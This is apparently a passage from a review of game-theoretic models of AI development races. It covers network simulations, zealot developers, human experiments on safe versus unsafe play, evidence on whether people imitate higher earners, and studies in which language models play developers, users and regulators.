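Networks are harder to analyse when fitness comes from a game. Lieberman and colleagues report a proof that deciding whether one strategy can invade another is then NP-hard in general. This means that no known method solves the problem efficiently for every large network, so researchers use simulations.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, simulated the basic race with developers who are Always Safe (AS) or Always Unsafe (AU). They compared four kinds of network:

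- a well-mixed population of 100;
- a square lattice of 32 × 32 = 1,024 developers with four neighbours each;
- a Barabási–Albert (BA) network of 1,000 developers, which grows by adding newcomers who prefer to link to well-connected members;
- a Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin (DMS) network of 1,000 developers, which grows in a similar way but contains many triangles, so that a developer's rivals are often rivals of one another.

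The last two are scale-free networks, in which most developers have few links and a few hubs have very many. Developers in these networks have four links on average.

Each simulation starts with strategies assigned at random. Each developer races against all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs. A random developer then compares its total with a random neighbour's and copies that neighbour's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi rule, with β = 1. One generation consists of Z such steps. The scale-free simulations ran for 10,000 generations and the others for 1,000. Cimpeanu and colleagues averaged 25 runs for each combination of settings. In the scale-free cases, they did 25 runs on each of ten networks.

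They show the shares of unsafe developers in colour maps and curves instead of percentages. For short races with s = 1.5, the pattern is as follows.

| Disaster risk | Well-mixed and lattice | Scale-free networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 (innovation zone) | unsafe | still largely unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 (dilemma zone) | unsafe, except for some safe practice near 0.78 on the lattice | little change at low risks, much less unsafe practice at high ones |
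| Above 0.78 (compliance zone) | safe | safe |

Scale-free networks shrink the part of the dilemma zone that needs regulation but do not eliminate it. The improvement is greater on DMS networks than on BA networks. In long races, scale-free networks make unsafe practice more common, mostly where risk-taking raises developers' average payoff but occasionally where safety would be better for them.

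Each scale-free result is based on 250 runs, so random variation between runs is a minor concern. The choice of settings is a greater concern, because the simulations cover only one value of β, one prize and two race lengths, and the results may not hold for others. The simulations also include no mutation and start from a mixture of strategies, so they do not test whether a lone safe developer could convert an unsafe industry.

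The network is also an assumption. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite evidence that collaboration networks among firms and researchers are very uneven, but acknowledge that nobody can be sure what the network of AI developers looks like. Their model also uses the same links for competition and imitation, but a start-up might well copy the safety practices of a large laboratory it doesn't compete with.

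### Why hubs favour safety in short races

The table for the star shows that hubs have great influence when the imitator moves first, but not why this influence should favour safety. A rough calculation suggests an answer. At a disaster risk of 0.5, with the published values, developers earn the following from each race:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 1.8 |
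| Unsafe developer | 75.6 | 38.25 |

If a safe hub and an unsafe hub each have 50 neighbours, half of them safe, the unsafe hub earns about 2,850 and the safe one 1,320. Both earn far more than their small neighbours, who therefore copy them. Once all the neighbours have done so, the safe hub's earnings rise to 2,550 because its neighbours are all safe, and the unsafe hub's fall to about 1,910 because its neighbours are now all unsafe rivals. If the hubs then compare earnings, the unsafe one copies the safe one.

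The hubs are then in effect comparing an all-safe industry with an all-unsafe one, which favours safety at any risk above 0.33. If they compare themselves before their neighbours have copied them, the unsafe hub does better. This may be why the simulations show an improvement in the dilemma zone but not a complete solution.

The mechanism requires hubs to be both rich and well connected. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total payoff by its number of neighbours, most of the improvement disappeared. In an earlier version of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), some long races on these adjusted networks had more undesirable unsafe practice than the well-mixed population or the lattice. The paper's recommendation to increase diversity among developers therefore depends on whether a company with 50 rivals runs 50 separate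 races and can win 50 prizes. That might be true of a conglomerate that sells AI products in many markets, but it does not fit a single race to build the most capable general system.

Uneven networks do not always help cooperation in other games either. Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derived the conditions under which weak selection favours contributing to a common pool. They averaged each player's payoffs instead of adding them up. In their simulations of 100 players with about four links each, a scale-free network was less favourable to cooperation than a random network or a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long-range ones. But when they added up the payoffs and joined two stars at their hubs, death-birth updating favoured cooperation whenever it benefited the group. This fits the explanation above, since the two hubs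 can then compare the results of their own neighbourhoods.

Wang and Su also examined every possible network of three to eight players. The fully connected network was the only one on which cooperation could never succeed in their game. If a few frontier developers all compete with one another, they form a fully connected network, so its structure would not help them cooperate.

### Developers fixed as safe

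Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe regardless of what they earned, starting with the most connected and working down. The literature calls such players zealots. A real example might be a company whose charter or licence rules out unsafe development. A developer counted as a hub if it had at least a third as many links as the most connected one.

In short races at a disaster risk of 0.5, unsafe practice fell sharply as the researchers turned hubs into zealots, especially on DMS networks. Converting the best-connected developers below hub level helped less, and the effect soon levelled off. When the researchers converted the same top 10 per cent starting with the least connected, unsafe practice did not fall steeply at first. At a risk of 0.1, where risk-taking is better for developers on average, zealots reduced unsafe practice much more gradually. Making hubs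 safe is therefore a fairly forgiving policy when nobody knows the risk of a short race, because it reduces risk-taking less when risk-taking is beneficial.

In long races, a single zealot in the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, was enough to make nearly every developer safe in most runs, even at a disaster risk of 0.1, where the model favours risk-taking. But the loss to developers is modest. With the published values, they average about 1.16 units per round if all are unsafe and 1.0 if all are safe, and people outside the race might gladly accept that difference.

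Zealots, who always develop safely, have little effect in a well-mixed population. If 10 of 100 developers are zealots and the rest are unsafe, again in a short race with a risk of 0.5, each zealot earns about 620 units in total and each unsafe developer about 4,160, so nobody copies the zealots. A safe hub can also fail to attract followers. If all 50 of its neighbours are unsafe, the hub earns 90 units, while a neighbour with only one other rival, also unsafe, earns 114. The published results for zealots start from a random mixture, so they probably overstate what one careful leader could do in an industry that is already unsafe.

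Subsidies hardly change this. In the 2020 version, the researchers made 10 per cent of the hubs zealots and gave them either extra speed, worth 200 units, or a payment of 10 million units, so large that any neighbour comparing itself with them would copy them. Both measures helped only very slightly. The payment worked better at low risks and the extra speed at high ones. One likely reason is that a subsidised hub persuades its neighbours to be safe but does not make safety profitable for them, so they can go back to being unsafe or fail to persuade anyone else. The claim that a small minority can ease the race "in nearly all cases" therefore needs qualifying. According to the supplement to the 2020 version, targeting very few developers does not solve the problem completely.

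### Unequal resources and changing ties

The developers in these simulations have the same speed, safety costs and chance of disaster, and differ only in their number of links. A hub is therefore rich because it enters more races, not because it has more computing power or better engineers. The links never change. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest letting developers or an outside authority alter them, but leave this for later research. In their 2026 review of social physics, Han and colleagues still found few attempts to quantify what AI regulation would achieve.

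Recent work on resources and market structure mostly calculates the best moves of forward-looking firms instead of simulating imitation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) fixes each laboratory's share of research and examines how much of the pressure to race comes from impatience, from ignoring the danger to others, and from the contest for the prize. Because the shares are fixed, the model cannot show a leader gaining share or a careful laboratory losing it.

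Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a counterpart to the zealot, a cautious public developer. They find that its entry can improve welfare in some circumstances, as can mergers. The public developer changes its rivals' incentives, so it does not need to be profitable or well connected, whereas a zealot has to do well to attract imitators.

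## Experiments with people

All the results so far depend on assumptions about behaviour. Experiments can test whether people in a small AI race choose as the models predict. They can also test whether people change strategy by copying others who earn more, as the Moran process and related processes assume.

### An AI race between two players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the race model directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward by one step, or Unsafe, which moved them by 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. These are the round payoffs of the basic race with its usual values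 and no detection. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who were level split it.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Unlike in the theoretical race, unsafe players did not finish sooner, so it no longer mattered whether payoffs were averaged per round. Losers faced no risk of a setback, an exemption that the original payoff matrix gave implicitly to conditionally safe developers.

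Two players who are always safe can expect 59 units each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each before allowing for setbacks. Safety is therefore better for the pair if the maximum risk is above 13 per cent. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, safety is risk-dominant when the maximum risk is above 66 per cent. The three treatments therefore fall into the three zones of the race model.

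| Maximum risk | Zone | Average share of unsafe choices | Chance that a winner with this share loses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | innovation | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | dilemma | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | compliance | 56% | 51% |

The averages come from 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round on. The researchers had recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific. Most of those who dropped out ran out of time or failed a test of whether they understood the rules.

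Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but found practically no difference. They also expected attitudes to risk, measured by participants' choices among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but found no significant relationship.

At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a participant whose rival was always safe could expect to earn 59 units by always being safe but only 12 by always being unsafe. The race model predicts that such a high personal risk will make developers safe without a regulator, but these participants did not behave that way. However, they could not learn from setbacks, which came only after the last decision. During the race, they saw each other's accumulated earnings before any losses, so a participant who copied whoever was earning more would have become unsafe at any level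 of risk.

The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment later, because a revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. Unsafe play was more common in this treatment, but it was run after the other two, in November 2024 and July 2025, and more of its participants were South African (69 per cent, compared with 23 per cent at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 43 per cent at 90 per cent). A simple comparison of averages gives p-values just under 0.05, but it treats the two members of a pair as independent, when in fact they reacted to each other. In regressions that allow for this and control for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude, the differences between treatments are not significant.

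### What went along with unsafe play

Since the data supported neither hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The strongest was that players responded to their rival's move in the previous round. In the simplest regression with this variable, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival's move had been unsafe. At the average level of unsafe play, this means a player would choose the unsafe option about 67 per cent of the time after an unsafe move by the rival and 46 per cent of the time after a safe one.

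The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. The preregistered regression gives every pair its own baseline. In that regression, the participant's own last action is the strongest predictor, and people who had just been unsafe tended to switch to safe. The effect of the rival's last action is less than half as large as in the comparable regression without baselines, and its p-value is 0.057. The baselines absorb anything that makes some pairs more unsafe than others. This could include early escalation between the two players, so the regression may understate how much they influenced each other.

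The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, a participant who was one step behind had about 1.3 times the odds of being unsafe as one who was level. This effect is significant only if the regression also includes the participant's first choice (p = 0.048, compared with 0.11 without it). Among participants who had been unsafe in the previous round, the estimated effect is reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to be unsafe again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because a participant can get ahead in this race only by being unsafe more often than the rival.

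Together, these variables explain little of what people did. McFadden's pseudo R², a common measure of fit for such regressions, is at most 0.04, whereas values of 0.2 to 0.4 count as excellent. Still, people responded to their rival to some extent in every version, and they also respond to each other's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Race models that allow only Always Safe (AS) and Always Unsafe (AU), such as the network simulations, therefore leave out this common behaviour.

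### A model fitted to the race

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of their experiment, with 100 players who copy one another by the Fermi rule. The strategies include AS, AU, Conditionally Safe (CS) and Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS), which starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last action. They chose this set after seeing that many participants started unsafe and later responded to their rivals.

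CAS is a useful addition to the theory. Against AS, it makes one unsafe move, stays half a step ahead for the rest of the race and wins the prize at very little risk. Constant safety is therefore never an equilibrium in this model. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, CS is the only equilibrium strategy. A CS player stays half a step behind an unsafe rival, and at that level of risk coming second is better than winning because only winners can suffer a setback.

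The reference case uses a selection intensity β of 2 and a mutation rate μ of 0.02. With selection this strong, nearly all play is unsafe at low risk. Unsafe play remains very common until the maximum risk reaches about 60 per cent, then drops sharply to almost zero. The model thus predicts the largest change in unsafe play between the two treatments in which people behaved alike.

With μ held at 0.05, the best fit is β = 0.01, for payoffs from about 5 to 122 units. In a population split equally between AS and AU, at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, unsafe players average 85 units and safe ones 32. A safe player who compares payoffs with an unsafe one is then practically certain to copy it if β = 2, but the probability is only 63 per cent if β = 0.01, not far from the 50 per cent expected if payoffs made no difference. In the same population at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, safe players earn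 more, and at the same β of 0.01 an unsafe player copies a safe one 56 per cent of the time.

Such weak selection makes it easy to match the data. With no selection at all, the four strategies would be equally common, and because they are symmetrical between safe and unsafe, exactly half of all choices would be unsafe at every level of risk. A forecast of 50 per cent for each treatment would have been wrong by only 14, 6 and 6 percentage points. Weakening selection therefore moves the model's predictions from the extremes towards both 50 per cent and the data, whether or not people imitate. The model's only real success as a forecast is the direction of the difference in the 10 per cent treatment, and that comparison is less reliable because the samples differed.

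### The same problem in the ultimatum game

Researchers had already argued about this kind of fit in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones.

Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, simulated a Moran process with 100 players whose strategies consisted of an offer and a minimum demand. For suitable combinations of selection intensity and mutation rate, the average offer was 30 to 50 per cent of the sum and the average demand 20 to 35 per cent, as in experiments. They explain the demands by relative payoffs. A player who makes fair offers and rejects low ones earns more than a stingier opponent,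 because only the fairer player's offers lead to a deal. The advantage comes from denying the opponent income, much like spite in a small population.

Rand and colleagues also ran an experiment with 140 online subjects, who played for 40 cents and then answered two survey questions about everyday life. Subjects who found it less clear who was successful in their daily lives offered more (p = 0.016) and demanded more (p = 0.029). Those who thought first impressions less accurate offered more (p = 0.031) but did not demand more. Rand and colleagues treat the answers as measures of the selection intensity and mutation rate under which their subjects had developed their strategies, and regard the results as support for the model. But the two questions are a very indirect way to measure either quantity, and many other things could make an uncertain person more generous.

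Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object that the match with average behaviour is weak evidence for the model. Mutants in the simulation get random offers and demands, spread evenly between 0 and 1, so without selection both average one half. Very strong selection pushes both towards zero. Adjusting the intensity of selection can therefore produce any average in between. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let mutants differ only slightly from the player they copied, offers and demands fell, and selection had to be weakened further to match the experiments.

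They also found that other features of the simulations differed from the data. Under weak selection and rare mutation, nearly everyone in a simulated population behaves alike at any given time, but the population's behaviour changes enormously over time. In experiments, people within one population differ a lot, while populations differ much less. Average offers and demands are also almost uncorrelated over time in the simulations, whereas offers in real populations are related to what responders will accept.

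The race model also does worse on features other than the average. In an even mix of its four strategies, which the model approaches as selection weakens, a player would be unsafe about 86 per cent of the time after an unsafe move by the rival and 14 per cent of the time after a safe one. In the experiment the figures were 67 and 46 per cent, a much weaker response. People seem to follow their rivals some of the time, but the model assumes that each player either always follows or never does.

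### Do people copy those who earn more?

The race experiment cannot show whether people imitate in the way the models assume. Each participant met one rival in one race and never saw how strategies had done in other races, so no strategy could spread through a population. A participant who switched to unsafe moves after the rival made one might have been copying, retaliating or trying to keep up.

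Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, set out to measure the copying rule. They divided 400 students into 25 groups of 16 and placed each group on a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges, giving each student four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, students played a prisoner's dilemma with all four neighbours, choosing either to cooperate with all of them or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. If only one defected, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. After every round, students saw what their neighbours had done and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten they changed every round.

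At first, 62 per cent of choices in the groups with fixed neighbours matched the rule "do what the most successful player in the neighbourhood did, yourself included". The share that didn't match, initially 38 per cent, fell by about 4 per cent of its value each round. With two actions, someone who chooses at random will match the rule half the time, so in the simple model that Traulsen and colleagues fitted, about 76 per cent of early choices were random and only 24 per cent were imitation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) therefore understates the share that imitation leaves unexplained when it cites 38 per cent. By the last round, the random share had fallen to about 30 per cent.

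Even this apparent rise in imitation may be misleading. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found that defection was almost always the most profitable action in a neighbourhood. Students who came to defect for any reason would therefore look like imitators. The researchers then shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, keeping each student's actions but assigning false neighbours, whom the student could not have copied. The real neighbourhoods matched the imitation rule only slightly better than the shuffled ones, although the difference was statistically significant. In an earlier experiment, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), more than 70 per cent of actions matched the rule. But in the paper's simulations of players who always followed the rule, cooperation ended up either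 at zero or close to 100 per cent, and never at the level observed in people.

Grujić and colleagues also describe a pattern that does not involve payoffs, known as moody conditional cooperation. When more of their neighbours had cooperated, students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again, but those who had just defected were less likely to start cooperating.

### Hiding the payoffs

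A more direct test for imitation is to withhold the information it depends on. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma on the same kind of lattice. All of them saw their neighbours' actions, but only 80 also saw their neighbours' earnings. If payoffs matter for copying, the two groups should behave differently.

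Cooperation fell from about 50 to about 30 per cent within ten rounds in both groups, but seeing that others earned more made people more likely to change action. When payoffs were equal, the fitted probability of changing was 29 per cent in both groups. When neighbours earned 10 points (€0.20) more, it was 44 per cent for people who could see payoffs and 35 per cent for those who could not.

Grujić and Lenaerts are cautious about calling this imitation, since a large difference in earnings might provoke an emotional reaction rather than a decision to copy. They analyzed every decision as an independent data point, although the decisions came from only nine groups of people who kept reacting to one another. The uncertainty is therefore larger than their very small p-values suggest.

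About two fifths of the effect of payoff differences remained when people could not see what others earned. This is likely in part because people whose neighbours do better are often doing badly themselves, which they can see without comparing. This fits aspiration learning, in which people repeat an action if it earned them as much as they had hoped and otherwise try something else. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016) proposes aspiration learning as an alternative to the evolutionary rules and shows that it can produce the moody pattern. A company that learned this way would abandon its safety practices when its own results were disappointing, even if it knew nothing about its rivals' results.

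More recent work suggests that people have no fixed copying rule. In six experiments with 1,941 people, *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) found that people adjust whom they learn from according to the rewards they have experienced. Someone who has been rewarded for copying successful people will do it more. In the models, this would mean that β changes over time.

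### Measured values and the values in AI models

Traulsen and colleagues also fitted the Fermi rule to their data, comparing each student with the most successful neighbour who had chosen the other action. They obtained a β of 1.20 per euro, with an error of 0.25. Comparing this with the AI models requires multiplying β by a typical payoff difference. In the experiment, a defector earns €0.40 more per round than a cooperator with the same neighbours. For the AI models, the next table uses the average difference between unsafe and safe developers when half of the developers are safe.

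| Setting | β | Payoff difference | Chance of copying the higher earner | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a prisoner's dilemma | 1.2 | €0.40 | 62% | 25 to 28% |
| Basic short race, disaster risk of 60% | 0.1 | 20 | 88% | almost none |
| Network simulations, disaster risk of 50% | 1 | 122 | practically 100% | none |
| Race experiment, reference model, maximum risk of 10% | 2 | 53 | practically 100% | 2% |
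| Race experiment, best fit, maximum risk of 10% | 0.01 | 53 | 63% | 5% |

The best fit to the race experiment gives about the same responsiveness as the students showed. The agreement may be partly accidental because the race data constrain the fit only weakly, but both figures are far below the values usually used in the AI models.

The effect of lower responsiveness depends on the number of developers. β would have to be about 0.024 for the basic short race to match the students' responsiveness. At that value and a disaster risk of 80 per cent, which is in the compliance zone, an industry of 100 developers would still be safe practically all the time in the long run. An industry of five would be safe 40 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent at β = 0.1. Lower responsiveness would therefore leave the zones unchanged in a large industry, but it would give chance much more influence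 on the outcome among a few frontier laboratories.

Selection among the students was nevertheless too strong for the weak-selection theorems to apply. With 16 players, the product of population size, β and the payoff difference is about 8, far above the range in which the one-third law holds.

Defectors among the students also held on to their strategy more firmly than cooperators did, a difference that β does not capture. At equal payoffs, the Fermi rule has everyone switch with a probability of 50 per cent, but the curves that Traulsen and colleagues fitted separately for the two actions give 53 per cent for cooperators and 31 per cent for defectors. If safe and unsafe developers switched at the same rates as cooperators and defectors, a lone safe developer among five would have about a 5 per cent chance of converting the industry when payoffs make no difference, instead of the neutral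 20 per cent.

Experiments and models differ most on exploration. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. Traulsen and colleagues count these switches as mutations because the players had no neighbour to copy the new strategy from. The mutation rate is about 5,000 times the maximum for the small-mutation limit with 100 players, and about 100 times the maximum with five.

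Not all of these switches were random, however. A student surrounded by cooperators may have realised that defecting would earn the most, and a defector may have cooperated in the hope that others would follow. The imitation models don't allow for such foresight or attempts to lead. Exploration decreased as the game went on but remained substantial.

People may also explore less when they can learn by watching others explore. The review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) reports several studies in which this happened, but describes the evidence as mixed. AI developers could do the same, since trying out a new precaution is expensive and competitors can learn from the result without paying for it. Models with a fixed mutation rate leave out this effect.

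Frequent exploration may also explain why the layout of the lattice made no difference. Cooperation started at about 70 per cent and declined in much the same way whether neighbours stayed the same or changed every round. In theory, fixed neighbours let cooperators form clusters that protect them from defectors, but spontaneous switching broke up the clusters in the experiment. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* notes that scale-free networks have not raised cooperation in experiments either. This is a reason to doubt that hubs would make an AI race safer, because the simulations that found this effect had strong selection and no exploration. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (2021) adds a theoretical reason. If players judge their success by their own standards, not by comparison with others, the same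 strategies do well on a large class of networks.

### From students and online workers to companies

These experiments test an assumption about learning under favourable conditions. The students played a game with two actions and saw, after every round, what each neighbour had done and earned. If people copy success only weakly in that setting, a modeller cannot simply assume copying in an industry where outsiders rarely know how much a safety practice costs or what it contributes to profits.

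These experiments cannot show how strongly companies respond to payoffs. A β measured per euro among students who earned about €15 has no obvious equivalent for a company with billions at stake. Companies employ analysts to study their competitors, so they could copy success more reliably than students do. But companies also have worse information, and their safety decisions may have to satisfy lawyers, investors and engineers who want different things.

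Students made 25 decisions in one session, and their choices became more regular with practice, whereas an AI developer decides how to test a major new model perhaps a few times a year, under conditions that change each time. The developer's choices might therefore resemble the students' erratic early choices more than their later ones, although no experiment has tested this.

Experiments in which participants play firms in a market are somewhat closer to the case of AI. Grujić and Lenaerts summarise one by Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007), in which people copied their competitors when they could see how successful those competitors were, and did so more when the difference in profit was larger. Information about people who were not competitors did not have this effect. Copying direct competitors allows spiteful practices to spread in small populations, so this result supports one of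 the more worrying predictions of the models. Other market experiments, however, have found no imitation of successful firms.

The race experiment has its own limits as a guide to how companies behave. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that real races involve many actors, regulation and concern for reputation, and that a setback in their game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would hold back to protect others. It also kept the rivalry constant and had no comparison group of people who developed a technology alone, so it does not measure how much competition increases unsafe play. The game included no fines, auditors or pledges, so it does not test the models' predictions about regulation.

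## Experiments with language models as players

Fernández Domingos and Han had to recruit hundreds of people for their AI race. A language model, an AI system that generates text in response to a prompt, can play such a race many times at little cost. Researchers can also change the prompt, for example to describe the developer as cautious, and replay the same game. Several groups have therefore put language models in the roles of developers, users and regulators. In their 2026 review of social physics, Han and colleagues propose such simulations as one way to study how AI development and regulation influence each other.

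### Users, developers and regulators

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) used Alalawi and colleagues' game between a user, a developer and a regulator. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Three copies of the same model played each game, one in each role, without communicating. A program called FAIRGAME (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025, *FAIRGAME*) wrote the roles and payoffs into the prompts and recorded the choices.

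Games lasted either one round or ten. The researchers varied the bonus for catching unsafe developers, the cost of enforcement, and what an unsafe system is worth to its user compared with a safe one (μ, either −0.1 or 0.2). In some games, the user's trust could depend on the regulator's reputation, as it does for the discriminating users in the evolutionary model. The next table compares the main tendencies in the one-round games with those in the evolutionary model.

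| Can trust depend on reputation? | Cost of enforcement | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.5 | unsafe developers, lax regulators | users mostly refuse, developers are divided, regulators often enforce | much like GPT-4o |
| No | 5 | unsafe developers, lax regulators | users mostly refuse, developers are divided, regulators often enforce | users adopt, developers are safe, regulators enforce |
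| Yes | 0.5 | users adopt, developers are safe, regulators enforce | as in the evolutionary model | users refuse, developers are unsafe, regulators are lax |
| Yes | 5 | users refuse, developers are unsafe, regulators are lax | more adoption and safety than without conditional trust | as in the evolutionary model |

Each language model clearly agrees with the evolutionary model in only one of the four rows, and the row differs between language models. The paper shows the rates in charts, and its main text does not state how many times the researchers ran each game, so small differences between settings mean little.

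When enforcement is cheap and trust depends on reputation, the game has two equilibria. GPT-4o chose the one in which everyone cooperates and Mistral Large the one in which nobody does, so their disagreement in the third row is less serious than it looks. A player who stops cooperating in the first equilibrium loses. In the second, a developer or regulator who starts cooperating loses 0.5 units, and a user who does so gains nothing. The evolutionary model favours the first because discriminating users can spread by drift, which cannot happen in a single game among three players.

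GPT-4o's refusals in the second row are harder to explain because they did not follow from the payoffs. When μ is 0.2, a user who adopts earns at least 0.8 units and a user who refuses earns nothing, yet GPT-4o tended to refuse when enforcement was expensive. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that it refused because its training data reflect the public's limited trust in AI.

Playing ten rounds changed the results again. When GPT-4o played the roles, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while user adoption stayed low throughout. This brought GPT-4o's behavior closer to the evolutionary predictions for a single encounter. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered. The most common outcome was that users adopted, developers acted safely and regulators enforced the rules, even when trust depended on reputation.

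The researchers also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a "risk-taking" user or a "strict" regulator, in one-round games with conditional trust, low enforcement costs and μ = −0.1. Refusal, unsafe development and lax regulation became the main outcome for both models in nearly every case. Without personalities, GPT-4o had cooperated in this setting. The paper's abstract warns that conditional trust may damage the "social pact", but with GPT-4o, whether it did so depended on the number of rounds and the personalities.

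### Adding a commentator

In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) added a fourth player, a commentator that can give up some of its payoff to investigate either the developer or the regulator. They used the same two language models, but only in one-round games. They gave the model a prompt listing all 16 combinations of choices with the payoffs of all four players, told it to maximise its rewards and asked only for its choice.

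When commentators could investigate developers, the results largely matched the evolutionary model. Developers mostly acted safely, and regulators were always lax because reporting had made enforcement unnecessary. Commentators investigated when a correct report improved their reputation enough, and users adopted the AI systems.

The evolutionary model gives enforcement a larger role when commentators can investigate regulators instead. But the language models playing regulators remained mostly lax, and those playing developers were unsafe more often than the theory predicts. The payoffs may partly explain this. The paper's example prompt sets the cost of enforcement at 5, whereas its main evolutionary results for self-interested commentators use 0.5. If the experiments used the higher cost, an enforcing regulator would lose money whenever the developer was safe.

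Balabanova and colleagues called the choices "Option A" and "Option B" so that words like "trust" would not sway the models. But in the example prompt, Option A is the cooperative choice for every player, so a model that tends to pick the first option would look cooperative. The introduction to the prompt also describes lax regulation before verification and fast development before caution. A model that matched the labels to the order of this description instead of to the payoffs would mix up the two options. Swapping the labels in half of the games would have revealed both problems.

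As with the three-player games, the paper gives the rates as charts and does not state the number of runs.

### Newer models in the AI race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with people. Seven newer models played the race that Fernández Domingos and Han had designed for human participants. Each model played against a copy of itself. The next table gives the share of unsafe choices at each maximum risk of losing everything. For the Gemini and GPT models, each figure comes from ten races. The evolutionary row uses the reference settings of Fernández Domingos and Han.

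| Player | Risk of 10% | Risk of 60% | Risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | nearly all | almost none | almost none |

The paper describes Claude Opus 5's choices at the lowest and highest risks. The middle entry follows from the model's overall average of 33 per cent over the first five rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 22 per cent.

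None of the language models reproduced the evolutionary prediction. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the predicted sharp switch from unsafe to safe play, but switched at a lower risk. Its choices match what is best for the two players together, since they do better if both play safe than if both take risks once the maximum risk exceeds 13 per cent. This may be a result of self-play, because a player whose rival is an exact copy can expect it to make the same choice in the same position, whereas a company cannot expect this of its competitors.

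GPT-5.4 nano's averages resemble those of people, but most of the difference between models and people doesn't show up in averages. Pham and colleagues grouped the players' first five rounds by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. Running one model many times is therefore more like asking one person the same question repeatedly than recruiting a varied group.

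The models also responded strongly to the attitude to risk described in the prompt. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious level to the least cautious raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The increase was 98 points for GPT-5.4 nano, whose play had hardly changed when the actual risk was raised from 10 to 90 per cent. Among people, by contrast, measured attitudes to risk had hardly mattered.

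Pham and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model made by Alibaba, understands the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. They report this test for no other model. Claude Opus 5 would presumably do far better, so Qwen's errors are no reason to dismiss Claude's results, but the test shows that a model can give a valid answer without correctly following the state of the game.

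Results from races with three to five players give little support to the prediction that more competitors lead to more risk-taking. GPT-5 nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4 nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues warn that the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of competition.

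### Letting strategies compete

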